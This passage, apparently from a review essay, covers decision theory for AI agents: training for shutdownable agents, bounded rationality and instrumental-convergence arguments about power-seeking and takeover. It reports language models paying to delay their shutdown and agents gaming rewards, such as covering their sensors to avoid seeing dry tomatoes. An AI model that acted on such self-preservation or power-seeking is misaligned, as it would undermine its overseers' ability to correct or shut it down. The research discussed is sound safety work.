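Suppose δ is 0.1 and P is 1/2. If the agent can handle goals with 51 sub-goals, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the true value. With 5,001 sub-goals, it is within about 0.01. The agent may know much less about rare events. If P is 0.001, the error with 51 sub-goals could be nearly seven times P.

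The proof uses goals that offer the agent a choice. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes lights a lamp. You ask the agent to pull it 100 times and light the lamp either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. Its first move commits it to one of these two outcomes, and a competent agent picks the more likely one. If you repeat this with other numbers in place of 30, you can see where the agent switches and estimate the chance that a pull lights the lamp.

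The method doesn't work for agents that only care about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. For other agents, the method can work even when the assumptions fail. The researchers recovered the probabilities with a low average error from agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee useless. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment.

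Neither theorem shows that an agent has a goal of its own. The first requires the observer to know the utility function beforehand. The second requires the agent to be good at pursuing whatever goal somebody else gives it. If you ask such an agent to swap an apple for a banana, then the banana for a carrot, then the carrot for an apple, it will competently make all three trades and you will end up with an apple again. Richens and colleagues emphasize that they don't assume the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern or Savage, which they say current agents violate.

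The theorems do support a narrower kind of coherence, which is consistency among beliefs. True probabilities are consistent with one another, so an agent whose choices reflect probabilities close to the true ones won't make mistakes as large as the bookmaker's about rain and the cancelled match. General competence therefore gives us some reason to expect consistent beliefs about whatever affects the agent's success, but no reason to expect stable preferences. Nor does it make the agent fully predictable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even if an agent knows exactly what its actions do in one environment, its behaviour there may not be enough to predict what it will do in another.

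### Training gaps on purpose

If training produces whatever raises the score, developers can also use it to produce incomplete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until somebody shuts the agent down. The agent should prefer a productive hour to an idle one, but have no preference between any trajectory that lasts an hour and any that lasts a day. Thornley wants incomplete preferences because the theorems implying that agents will resist shutdown assume complete ones, and because an agent with incomplete preferences needn't be exploitable if it plans well.

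Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. Suppose it can leave its shutdown time alone or pay one point to make a longer run more likely:

| | Chance of a long run | Score if short | Score if long | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Pay to delay shutdown | 0.9 | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

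An ordinary expected utility maximizer would pay. Thornley's agent compares 4 + 10 with 3 + 9 and doesn't pay, because paying makes both the short run and the long run worse.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a reward to train this pattern, and Cullen and colleagues tried it on more advanced systems. In one of their grids, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. It goes through the same grid 32 times and can't remember which lengths it chose before. Each time it collects a coin, its reward is

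λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of lengths available, and a is how often the agent has already chosen this length. The team set λ to 0.9. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally good. The other factor penalizes repetition. If the agent has chosen the long run four times, then on its fifth run this factor is 0.9² = 0.81 for another long run and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 for a short one. Because the agent can't remember its choices, it does best by choosing each length with equal probability and then collecting the most valuable coins it can.

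A perfectly trained agent keeps choosing at random no matter what the coins are worth. This means it has a gap in its preferences rather than being indifferent, by Thornley's test of slightly improving one option.

A later version of the paper, *Towards shutdownable agents*, trained two eight-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written multiple-choice problems. It tested the models on new kinds of task, and then on problems like the one in the table above, where the model could pay to influence when it would shut down. None of the training problems included that option.

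| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of problems where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The models almost never chose a poor run, short or long, so they had kept their preferences between runs of the same length. The result on influencing shutdown is encouraging because the models had to apply what they had learned to a new kind of choice. But Thornley's theory requires them never to give anything up to influence shutdown, and the trained Qwen model would still do so about three times in ten if it picked options according to these probabilities. Llama also partly learned the wrong lesson, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing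 so would have improved its score in both short and long runs.

These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, but they are enough to show that training doesn't always complete a system's preferences. Before it was trained with the special reward, Qwen chose the longer run almost every time, and the grid agents with an ordinary reward settled on one length in each grid. A developer who doesn't try to create this gap in preferences probably won't get it.

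Thorstad objects that the gap makes the agent lose a lot of value. He compares Thornley's agent to someone who reasons that she will be richer if she doesn't pay her taxes, whether or not she goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. In the grid with the two coins, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, while one that presses it half the time collects 3 on average. If the distant coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that chose the same length. Thornley intends the agent to ignore its influence over shutdown and argues that it can still be useful, but the team hasn't yet tested this. Until someone does, developers who compete on total output have a reason to prefer the ordinary agent. Further training Thornley's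 agent on total coins would reward it for pressing the button every time.

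## Decision theory for agents with limited computation

Even an agent with complete preferences and every reason to be consistent couldn't maximize expected utility exactly, because it would have too many plans to compare. Suppose it chooses between two actions at each step. If it ignores what happens along the way, the number of plans doubles with every step, giving 1,024 plans for ten steps and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. If it sees one of two things happen after each action and can react, a plan must also cover everything it might see:

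| Steps | Choices the plan must settle | Possible plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

An agent may not need to check every plan, so the count alone doesn't prove that the task is hopeless. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) note in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that efficient methods exist for an agent that knows how its actions change the world and can see what state the world is in. Almost any real agent lacks at least one of these kinds of knowledge, and then there is no efficient method for finding the exact best plan. Beliefs raise a similar problem. Levine points out that an exact Bayesian update requires a sum over every possible state of the world, and fifty yes-or-no facts allow about 10¹⁵ states.

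Real agents therefore have to fall short of the theory. If they do so in systematic ways, different laws might describe them.

### The best program for a given machine

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. The program could first work out how long to think about each move, but that also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move. Ortega and colleagues add that subtracting a penalty for thinking from the agent's utility gives it a new quantity to maximize. Maximizing that quantity also takes thinking, which requires another penalty, and so on without end.

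Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by asking for the best program instead of the best action. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in the environments E, taking into account any time lost to thinking. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the highest V. Some agent can therefore always meet the standard of running a best program for its machine, whereas no chess computer can meet the standard of perfect play.

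That program may still be very hard to find. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs, and Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which one plays chess best. The designer now has to do the searching instead of the agent, and has more time for it but may still fail.

Russell and Subramanian do find the best programs for some simpler machines. One example is a mail sorter that has to put each letter in a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three rules for reading addresses, with the numbers they use to illustrate their method. A quick rule takes 2 seconds and scores 0.2 points per letter on average, a medium rule takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and a slow rule takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds. When it does, the machine acts on the best rule it has finished.

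If the machine runs the quick rule and then the medium one, it has a quick answer after 2 seconds and a better one after 7. The next letter has a 50 per cent chance of arriving between those times and a 30 per cent chance of arriving later, so this program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 points. Now suppose a faster chip cuts the quick rule to one second:

| Program | Quick rule takes 2 seconds | Quick rule takes 1 second |
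|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 | 0.28 |

With the old chip, the machine does equally well whether or not it runs the quick rule before the medium one, but with the new chip, running both is clearly best. If the machine knew exactly when the next letter would arrive, it would do best to run only the highest-earning rule that finishes in time.

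The best program here combines two rules. If they read a smudged 7 differently, the machine will send identical letters to different bins, depending on when the next letter arrives. Someone who records only the letters and their bins will think the machine inconsistent, but no other arrangement of the rules earns more. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students, and Russell and Subramanian agree with him that the best procedure may be "neither elegant nor illuminating".

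Like the shortest path through the maze, bounded optimality is still a law in the sense that it provides a standard for judging any program. But it doesn't imply that the agent has coherent preferences, because the utility function belongs to the designer and the machine may contain nothing that represents it. To predict what a bounded-optimal agent will do, you need to know its hardware, its usual tasks, and what counts as success.

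### Subtracting the cost of thinking

The cognitive scientists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. They suggest that for a given kind of decision, people should use the mental strategy h that maximizes

E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources that h uses]

Using those resources means giving up whatever else the person could have done with them. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved this problem for most decisions, at least roughly, and have left us with simple rules that work well. People therefore don't have to solve it in their heads, which would restart the regress. Lieder and Griffiths expect the rules to be imperfect, because the processes that produced them are also limited.

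One such rule is to take the first option that is good enough. Someone who wants to win at least $5 may accept the second of seven gambles without looking at the other five, because it pays more than $5 whatever happens. An expected utility maximizer who could examine gambles without effort would look at all seven. But suppose there are many gambles, each equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $10, and examining one takes 20 cents' worth of effort. If the maximizer has found one worth $8, the next has a one in five chance of beating it, by $1 on average, so looking at it is worth exactly 20 cents. She should accept anything above $8 and keep looking otherwise. If each look takes $1.25 worth of effort, she should accept anything above $5.

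### Choice probabilities from the cost of information

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun get a more specific law by deriving the form of the cost. They picture deliberation as a search in which the agent draws options at random until it finds one in a target set. The derivation goes as follows:

1. If a fraction p of the options is in the target set, the agent needs 1/p draws on average.
2. Assume that the cost depends only on p, and is higher when p is smaller.
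3. Assume that costs add up when the agent narrows its options in stages. Cutting eight options to one means halving them three times, so it must cost three times as much as halving them once.
4. Only a logarithm behaves this way, so the cost is −(1/β) log p, where β is a positive number that sets how cheap information is.

An agent usually ends up with a probability of choosing each option instead of a definite choice. Suppose it would choose act a with probability q(a) before deliberating and P(a) afterwards. The information cost of the change is then (1/β) Σ P(a) log(P(a)/q(a)), which is zero if deliberation changes nothing. Subtracting this from expected utility gives a quantity that Ortega and Braun call free energy, after its counterpart in thermodynamics. The choice probabilities that maximize it are

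P(a) = q(a) × e^(βU(a)) / Σ q(b) × e^(βU(b))

The sum is over all available acts b. As *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) explains, an agent with β = 0 follows its initial probabilities and comes closer to perfect rationality as β grows.

Take two acts with utilities 1 and 0 that the agent is initially equally likely to choose. The halves cancel, so it picks the better act with probability e^β/(e^β + 1). This is 0.73 if β is 1 and 0.99 if β is 5. It may seem odd that an agent would do best by choosing the worse act 27 per cent of the time, but with β = 1 certainty costs more than it is worth:

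| Probability of the better act | Expected utility | Information cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no deliberation) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 1 (certainty) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The agent's choice also depends on the initial probabilities. If, out of habit, the agent starts with a 90 per cent chance of choosing the worse act, it picks the better one 23 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 94 per cent of the time when β is 5.

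The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this. It could draw one of the two equally likely acts at random and take it if it is the better one. If it is the worse one, the agent could take it with probability e^(−β) and otherwise draw again. With β = 1, the agent accepts 37 per cent of its draws of the worse act, so it ends up with the better act with probability 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73. Ortega and colleagues use a rule of this kind to explain how an agent could choose well among a million options after looking at only a few. In their view, the agent tries to maximize utility and unexpectedly runs out of resources, and only an outside observer sees it as trading utility against the resources it uses.

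The formula does rule out some behaviour. Suppose the initial probabilities are equal, and the agent picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time. The odds are about 2.72 to 1 in each case, and they multiply, so the agent must pick A over C with odds of about 7.39 to 1, or 88 per cent of the time. If it picked A over C only 60 per cent of the time, no utilities would fit all three choices with the same β.

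But the logarithm is a substantial assumption. Finding a one-in-64 option takes eight times as many draws as finding a one-in-eight option, yet the formula only doubles the penalty. If every draw takes a second and every second matters equally, the penalty should instead be proportional to the number of draws. The same is true for the gambler who loses 20 cents with every look.

### Whether any mistake can count as optimal

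A theory can fit almost any behavior if the observer may choose the costs freely. If the gambler accepts anything above $2, we can say that each look costs her $3.20, and every other cutoff between $0 and $10 also matches some cost. Ortega and Braun's formula fits any behavior if we may choose the initial probabilities, because we can set them equal to how often the agent takes each act and give every act the same utility. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that any behavior is optimal by some standard, which is also why Shah could supply a utility function for a twitching robot.

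In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that researchers use different constraints for different mental abilities, such as limited time in one model, limited memory in another and limited attention in a third. They worry that this leads to "just-so" stories, and propose using a single limit on how much information a system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths reply that limited time differs from limited memory. They also say that researchers must measure the constraints they assume, or test them separately. If researchers can only estimate a constraint by fitting it to people's choices, they should judge the model by whether it predicts something other than those choices.

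Suppose the gambler accepts any gamble worth more than $5, and we infer that examining each one is as bad for her as losing $1.25. If the gambles are now worth up to $20 and are no harder to examine, she should accept only those worth about $13 or more. If she still accepts anything above $5, the explanation is wrong. We could also check the $1.25 estimate by timing her and finding out how much we would have to pay her to spend the same time on an equally tiring task.

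Psychologists have tested people on a task where they earn points for correct judgments, such as whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. Participants decide how long to watch, but every extra second delays their next chance to earn points. Researchers can therefore calculate how much evidence someone should gather to earn the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen compared people with this optimum in 2014 and found that people gather too much evidence before deciding. The theory is therefore testable, and it failed to describe these people. Someone could save it by adding that people hate being wrong, but would then have to measure how much.

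He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, used a task that makes each person's planning visible and found that people quickly learn to plan more or less depending on the costs and benefits of planning. Adjusting in the right direction is weaker than planning optimally, but it is enough to predict that people will plan less if the costs of planning rise.

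The same question arises for language models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave four models 3,000 puzzles. In each puzzle, two of up to sixteen variables determine the output, and the model has to identify the pair from a set of records. It can test the pairs one at a time or use each record to eliminate several pairs. The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination as the number grew. Hu and colleagues call this compelling evidence that efficient use of resources emerges even when training doesn't penalize long reasoning.

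The evidence is weaker than that. In some puzzles, the output is positive only when exactly one of the two variables is on, so a single record eliminates fewer pairs. The Qwen models almost never switched to elimination in these puzzles. Hu and colleagues count this as efficient too, arguing that keeping track of so many remaining pairs may take more effort than it saves. They infer this effort instead of measuring it, so they could call the models efficient whether or not they switched. The number of possible pairs and the number of records also explain little of the variation in strategy, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 0 means that they don't help at all.

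Computation should be easier to measure in AI systems than in people, because we can count tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces as it reasons. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) proposes dividing the resources an agent uses on a task by the least it could have used. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a model several problems and one token limit for all of them, so using too many tokens on an early problem leaves fewer for the rest. Zhao and colleagues say that models can't inherently estimate how much computation a task requires. They trained models to do this in advance, skip problems that weren't worth attempting and divide the tokens among the others. In mathematics, this raised scores by up to 417 per cent over the best alternative method using the same underlying model, which suggests that the alternative used its tokens badly.

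*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) also reports that reasoning models fail to ration computation across questions. Training can improve this. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each answer by choosing between almost no reasoning, brief reasoning and extended reasoning. The reward favored each choice at a different response length. The model's average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and its short answers were more accurate than its long ones, which suggests that it used less reasoning on easier problems. In both training methods, token use affected the model's score. Developers who reward only correct answers have less reason to expect a model to ration its computation.

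## Predicting what a capable agent will achieve and the means it will use

No chess program can search every line of play to the end, but the best ones beat any human. So an agent with limited computation can still be far more capable than the people trying to predict it. Yudkowsky argued in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that they can predict the result even without being able to predict the agent's moves.

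Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player helps him predict how the game will end, though not the next move, because it leads him to put more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, if a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict her turns, but you can predict that you will end up at the airport.

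Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An editor rejected his attempt at a story about a superhumanly intelligent character and told him that nobody could write one. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as it does by making the same moves. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you can't predict all of its moves. Running a second copy of the program would let you predict them, but it would also let you play as well as Deep Blue. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the unpredictability of AI as an impossibility result.

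Arbital uses a thought experiment to show that you still know something about Deep Blue when you can't predict its exact moves. Before each of its turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities, so you have exactly the same expectations about either player's next move. But if Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that you missed why the move is good, and you expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you conclude that it drew a bad one, and you expect to win sooner. You can react differently to the same move only because you can't work out everything that follows from your own probabilities.

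### What the forecaster has to know

To predict that a friend driving you to the airport will get you there, you have to know that she wants you to catch your flight and that she drives and knows the city well enough. If she secretly wants you to miss it, her knowledge of the streets makes you less likely to arrive.

An agent can surprise you even if it is less capable than you are. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, pointed out that an opponent who moves at random will surprise you, yet you can confidently predict that you will win. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an AI system that is less competent than people overall might still baffle them by searching for solutions where they wouldn't look. And in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, you already know the best moves, so a superhuman opponent can't surprise you with better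 ones.

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that these forecasts were special. One said that you can't predict a pinball's path off the bumpers but you know it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether that made gravity a genius. Another replied that you could prove the ball will reach the bottom from the chances of its bouncing left or right at each point. Knowing the chances of each of Kasparov's moves wouldn't let you prove that he will win, because you also need to know that he is trying to win.

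A third reader compared Kasparov with a thermostat. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The reader thought all control systems work this way and saw nothing mysterious in it. The comparison is good, and it shows that a successful forecast of this kind is little evidence that the system maximizes expected utility. A thermostat has no beliefs about the weather and doesn't average over probabilities. We can predict the temperature because the thermostat corrects deviations from a target we know.

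### Playing without a queen

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the chess example to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on its website. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they say that they couldn't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17, but could easily predict that it would beat them. They expect that as AI systems that act in the real world get smarter, it will become harder to predict what the systems do and easier to predict that they will get whatever they are aiming for.

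Critics of the chess analogy reply that winning depends on more than skill. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes an experiment, done before the book appeared, in which the blogger titotal played ten games against Stockfish with the program missing its queen, and lost only one. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reaches a similar conclusion from chess ratings. AlphaZero is rated about 3,500 and a typical grandmaster about 2,500. If each missing pawn lowers a player's rating by about 200 points, a missing queen should bring AlphaZero down to about 1,500. By the usual formula, a grandmaster 1,000 points ahead should score about 99.7 per cent of the points.

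Chess may be a poor guide to how much intelligence matters elsewhere. In LessWrong's discussion of titotal's experiment, one commenter argued that chess is only a bit more complex than noughts and crosses, and that in life as a whole even a small advantage in intelligence is probably decisive. Another replied that people act under great uncertainty, so the advantage might only show on average over a very long time and might not decide a single struggle for world domination. But a program can win without being anywhere near perfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that Stockfish beats every human even though it rates some drawn positions as being in its favour. So the forecast depends on the agent's skill and resources compared with its opponents', and on whether its skill covers the contest they are in.

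Some things are unpredictable for everyone. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold every time the ball hits a disk. An initial error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces, so no agent, however intelligent, can predict where the ball goes next. But a player with flippers can wait to see where the ball goes and hit it again. Chaos is a much bigger problem for an agent that can act only once than for one that can make corrections along the way.

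Chess outcomes are also easier to predict because the rules define what counts as winning. If we don't know an AI system's goal, we learn little from predicting that it will succeed.

### Bostrom's three grounds

In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three grounds on which we might predict the behaviour of a superintelligence:

- Design. If developers can give the system the goal they intend, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that it will do so more effectively the more intelligent it is.
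- Inheritance. If they create it by copying a human brain in detail, it may keep that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them.
- Convergent instrumental reasons. Some means are useful for so many goals that we can expect many agents to pursue them, whatever they ultimately want.

We can use design or inheritance to find out an agent's goal, and then forecast as in the airport example. Only convergent instrumental reasons might let us predict what an agent will do when we know nothing about its goal. Bostrom needs them because he also defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. His convergent means are self-preservation, keeping the same goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described similar "drives" in 2008, well before anyone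 could test the idea on a capable AI agent, so the claim is at least the kind of advance prediction that Ngo asked for.

### Counting goals

A small example illustrates the argument. An agent has two buttons. Pressing the first puts the world in state A for good, while pressing the second lets the agent choose later between states B, C and D. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw its utility for each state independently from the same continuous distribution. It will press the first button only if A is the best of the four. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so three quarters of the possible utility functions favour the second button. If the second button keeps k states open, that share is k/(k + 1).

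The draws don't have to be independent. Any four different utilities, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. A gets the highest utility in six of these, and the agent prefers the second button in the other 18.

The result depends on the agent being able to choose between B, C and D. If the second button led to one of them at random, its value would be the average of their utilities. If the distribution of utilities is symmetric around its mean, that average is as likely to be below the utility of A as above it, so only half of the utility functions would favour the second button.

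Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general theorems of this kind in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticizes them. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and may give later rewards less weight. The power of a state is roughly how well the agent could do from there if it chose perfectly, averaged over the reward functions it might have. The team proved two main results:

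1. Suppose that one state offers all the possible futures that another does, or a copy of them with the states relabelled. If you consider every way of reassigning the rewards among the states, the state with more futures has the greater power at least as often as the other.
2. If two actions lead to separate regions, and the futures in one include a copy of those in the other, then moving to the larger region is optimal at least as often.

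In one of their examples, the agent can enter one of two rooms, each of which contains several states, or shut down. Shutting down is permanent, so it is like pressing the first button. Most ways of assigning the rewards therefore favour staying on. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the future will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that they give no extended argument for this conjecture and that it doesn't follow from the theorems.

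Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, connects the same idea to Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, but an agent that survives could bring about nearly the same future by doing nothing, or it could do something else. Similarly, an agent that gets free information can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. Money, energy and computing power let an agent do more of whatever it wants.

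### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

Bostrom infers that because certain things would help most agents, many agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow rejects this inference. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't going to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much of his time and probably fail. If an AI system wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving its own mind first would delay the delivery.

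We can add a risk to the example with the buttons to see how much this matters. Suppose that the utilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the second button now fails with probability p, leaving the agent with an outcome worth 0. The agent presses this button if (1 − p) times the utility of the best state the button would open is greater than the utility of A. The best state's utility averages k/(k + 1), so the share of agents that press the button is (1 − p) × k/(k + 1).

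| Chance of failure | Three states open | 99 states open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 66% |
| 1/2 | 37.5% | 49.5% |

If the attempt fails half the time, most agents won't make it, no matter how many states they could open.

People have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence will be able to acquire resources and technology at little cost. He replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so this claim assumes we know something about its desires. He is right about costs such as having to deceive somebody, which matter only to an agent that minds deceiving. But p in the example depends on the agent's ability. A more capable agent is less likely to fail, whatever it wants, so greater capability makes more agents willing to try.

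Thorstad adds that agents can seek power to different degrees. He would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money and influence, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument that AI systems will disempower humanity therefore has to show that they will want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, not just that they will seek it.

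### Goals don't come out of a hat

The three-quarters figure comes from treating an agent's goals as a random draw, but developers train AI systems for particular purposes. Thorstad points out that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were shuffled. An agent that values state A most presses the first button, even though it would do otherwise under 18 of the 24 assignments. He thinks the best interpretation of the theorems is that such an agent is lucky, since slightly different training could easily have given it values that favour staying on. To support that interpretation, someone would have to show that small changes in training have roughly the same effect as shuffling the values at random.

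He also shows that the count depends on how we divide up the states. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it might count sheep, for example. In the button example, if the first button led to a choice between nine of twelve states instead of to A alone, three quarters of utility functions would favour pressing it. Developers could then apparently make most agents harmless by giving them enough harmless states to choose from.

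The obvious reply is that an agent with no interest in sheep won't care which kind it counts, so all these states are really one. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it also undermines the original argument. If we can't count states until we know which differences matter to the agent, we can't conclude much from counting shutdown as one state and staying on as many. Shah and others raised the same problem about utility functions, since the theory excludes very little until somebody specifies the outcomes.

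Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that training often produces goals nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that earned reward for seeing few dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such failures will become rarer as systems train on more varied material. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused. This suggests that the model understood what people would object to, but what a system says it would do is weak evidence of what it will do.

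The tomato agent also shows why neither side should rely on random draws. Its goal was wrong but closely related to the reward. If we know roughly what goals a training method produces, we can ask directly what means would serve them. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A coffee-fetching robot therefore has a reason to stay switched on, regardless of what most other goals would favour. How much it would sacrifice to stay on depends on what else it cares about.

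### How strong the tendencies are

Gallow sets training aside and assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence has random desires. He finds that it will be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. By a bias he means that if n acts are available, the agent's chance of choosing the favoured one is greater than 1 in n. He doesn't find that it would probably seek survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources.

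Such a bias can be slight. Suppose one act guarantees an outcome, and each of two others leads to a coin toss between two outcomes of its own. If we draw all five utilities independently from the same bell curve, the first act is best for about 37 per cent of agents, and each of the others for about 32 per cent. The average of two draws is usually less extreme than a single draw, so the first act is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst.

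The bias towards more choices, seen in the button example, can be large. But Gallow argues that it isn't the same as a bias towards power. Thorstad reports Gallow's example of an agent that disempowers humanity and might thereby lose options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. The bias towards keeping one's desires is also disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

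Gallow draws an agent's desire for each possible world at random, independently of its desires for other worlds. Critics object that an agent that likes one world full of paperclips will probably like a similar one. Gallow replied to a critic online that he had picked the most natural distribution he could think of, and that anyone who thinks random desires favour power should specify a distribution. That is a fair demand, because the size of the tendency depends on the distribution.

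### Forecasts that don't depend on the goal

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, that we have no reason to think it favours one outcome over another, that we can't rule out any utility function, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't choose a particular probability distribution over utility functions. He compares situations by the lotteries an agent could bring about in them. If one situation offers every lottery that a second does and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. It will almost certainly choose the first if being there would let it take any lottery the second offers and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. In that case, it will also accept some small risk to reach the first situation.

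We can therefore predict, without knowing its goal, that an expected utility maximizer will almost always take a free resource that really does help with everything. It also won't give anything up to avoid free information, and it won't choose to be destroyed when it could survive without giving anything up, unless it cares intrinsically about whether it survives. An agent could also dislike the act of acquiring power, as Tarsney acknowledges. He thinks that if we don't know its preferences, we should consider such an aversion no more likely than an attraction. But developers who train a system to avoid seeking power have some evidence about its preferences.

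These forecasts rarely apply exactly, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power predicts which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

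| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to promote the one good outcome. We need to know which kind of agent it is before we can say which option gives it more power in a sense that predicts its choice.

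The problem largely disappears if an agent can get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney shows that such power would tempt most expected utility maximizers, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. If AI systems instead operate in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power is risky, he thinks instrumental convergence may help relatively little in predicting what they will do.

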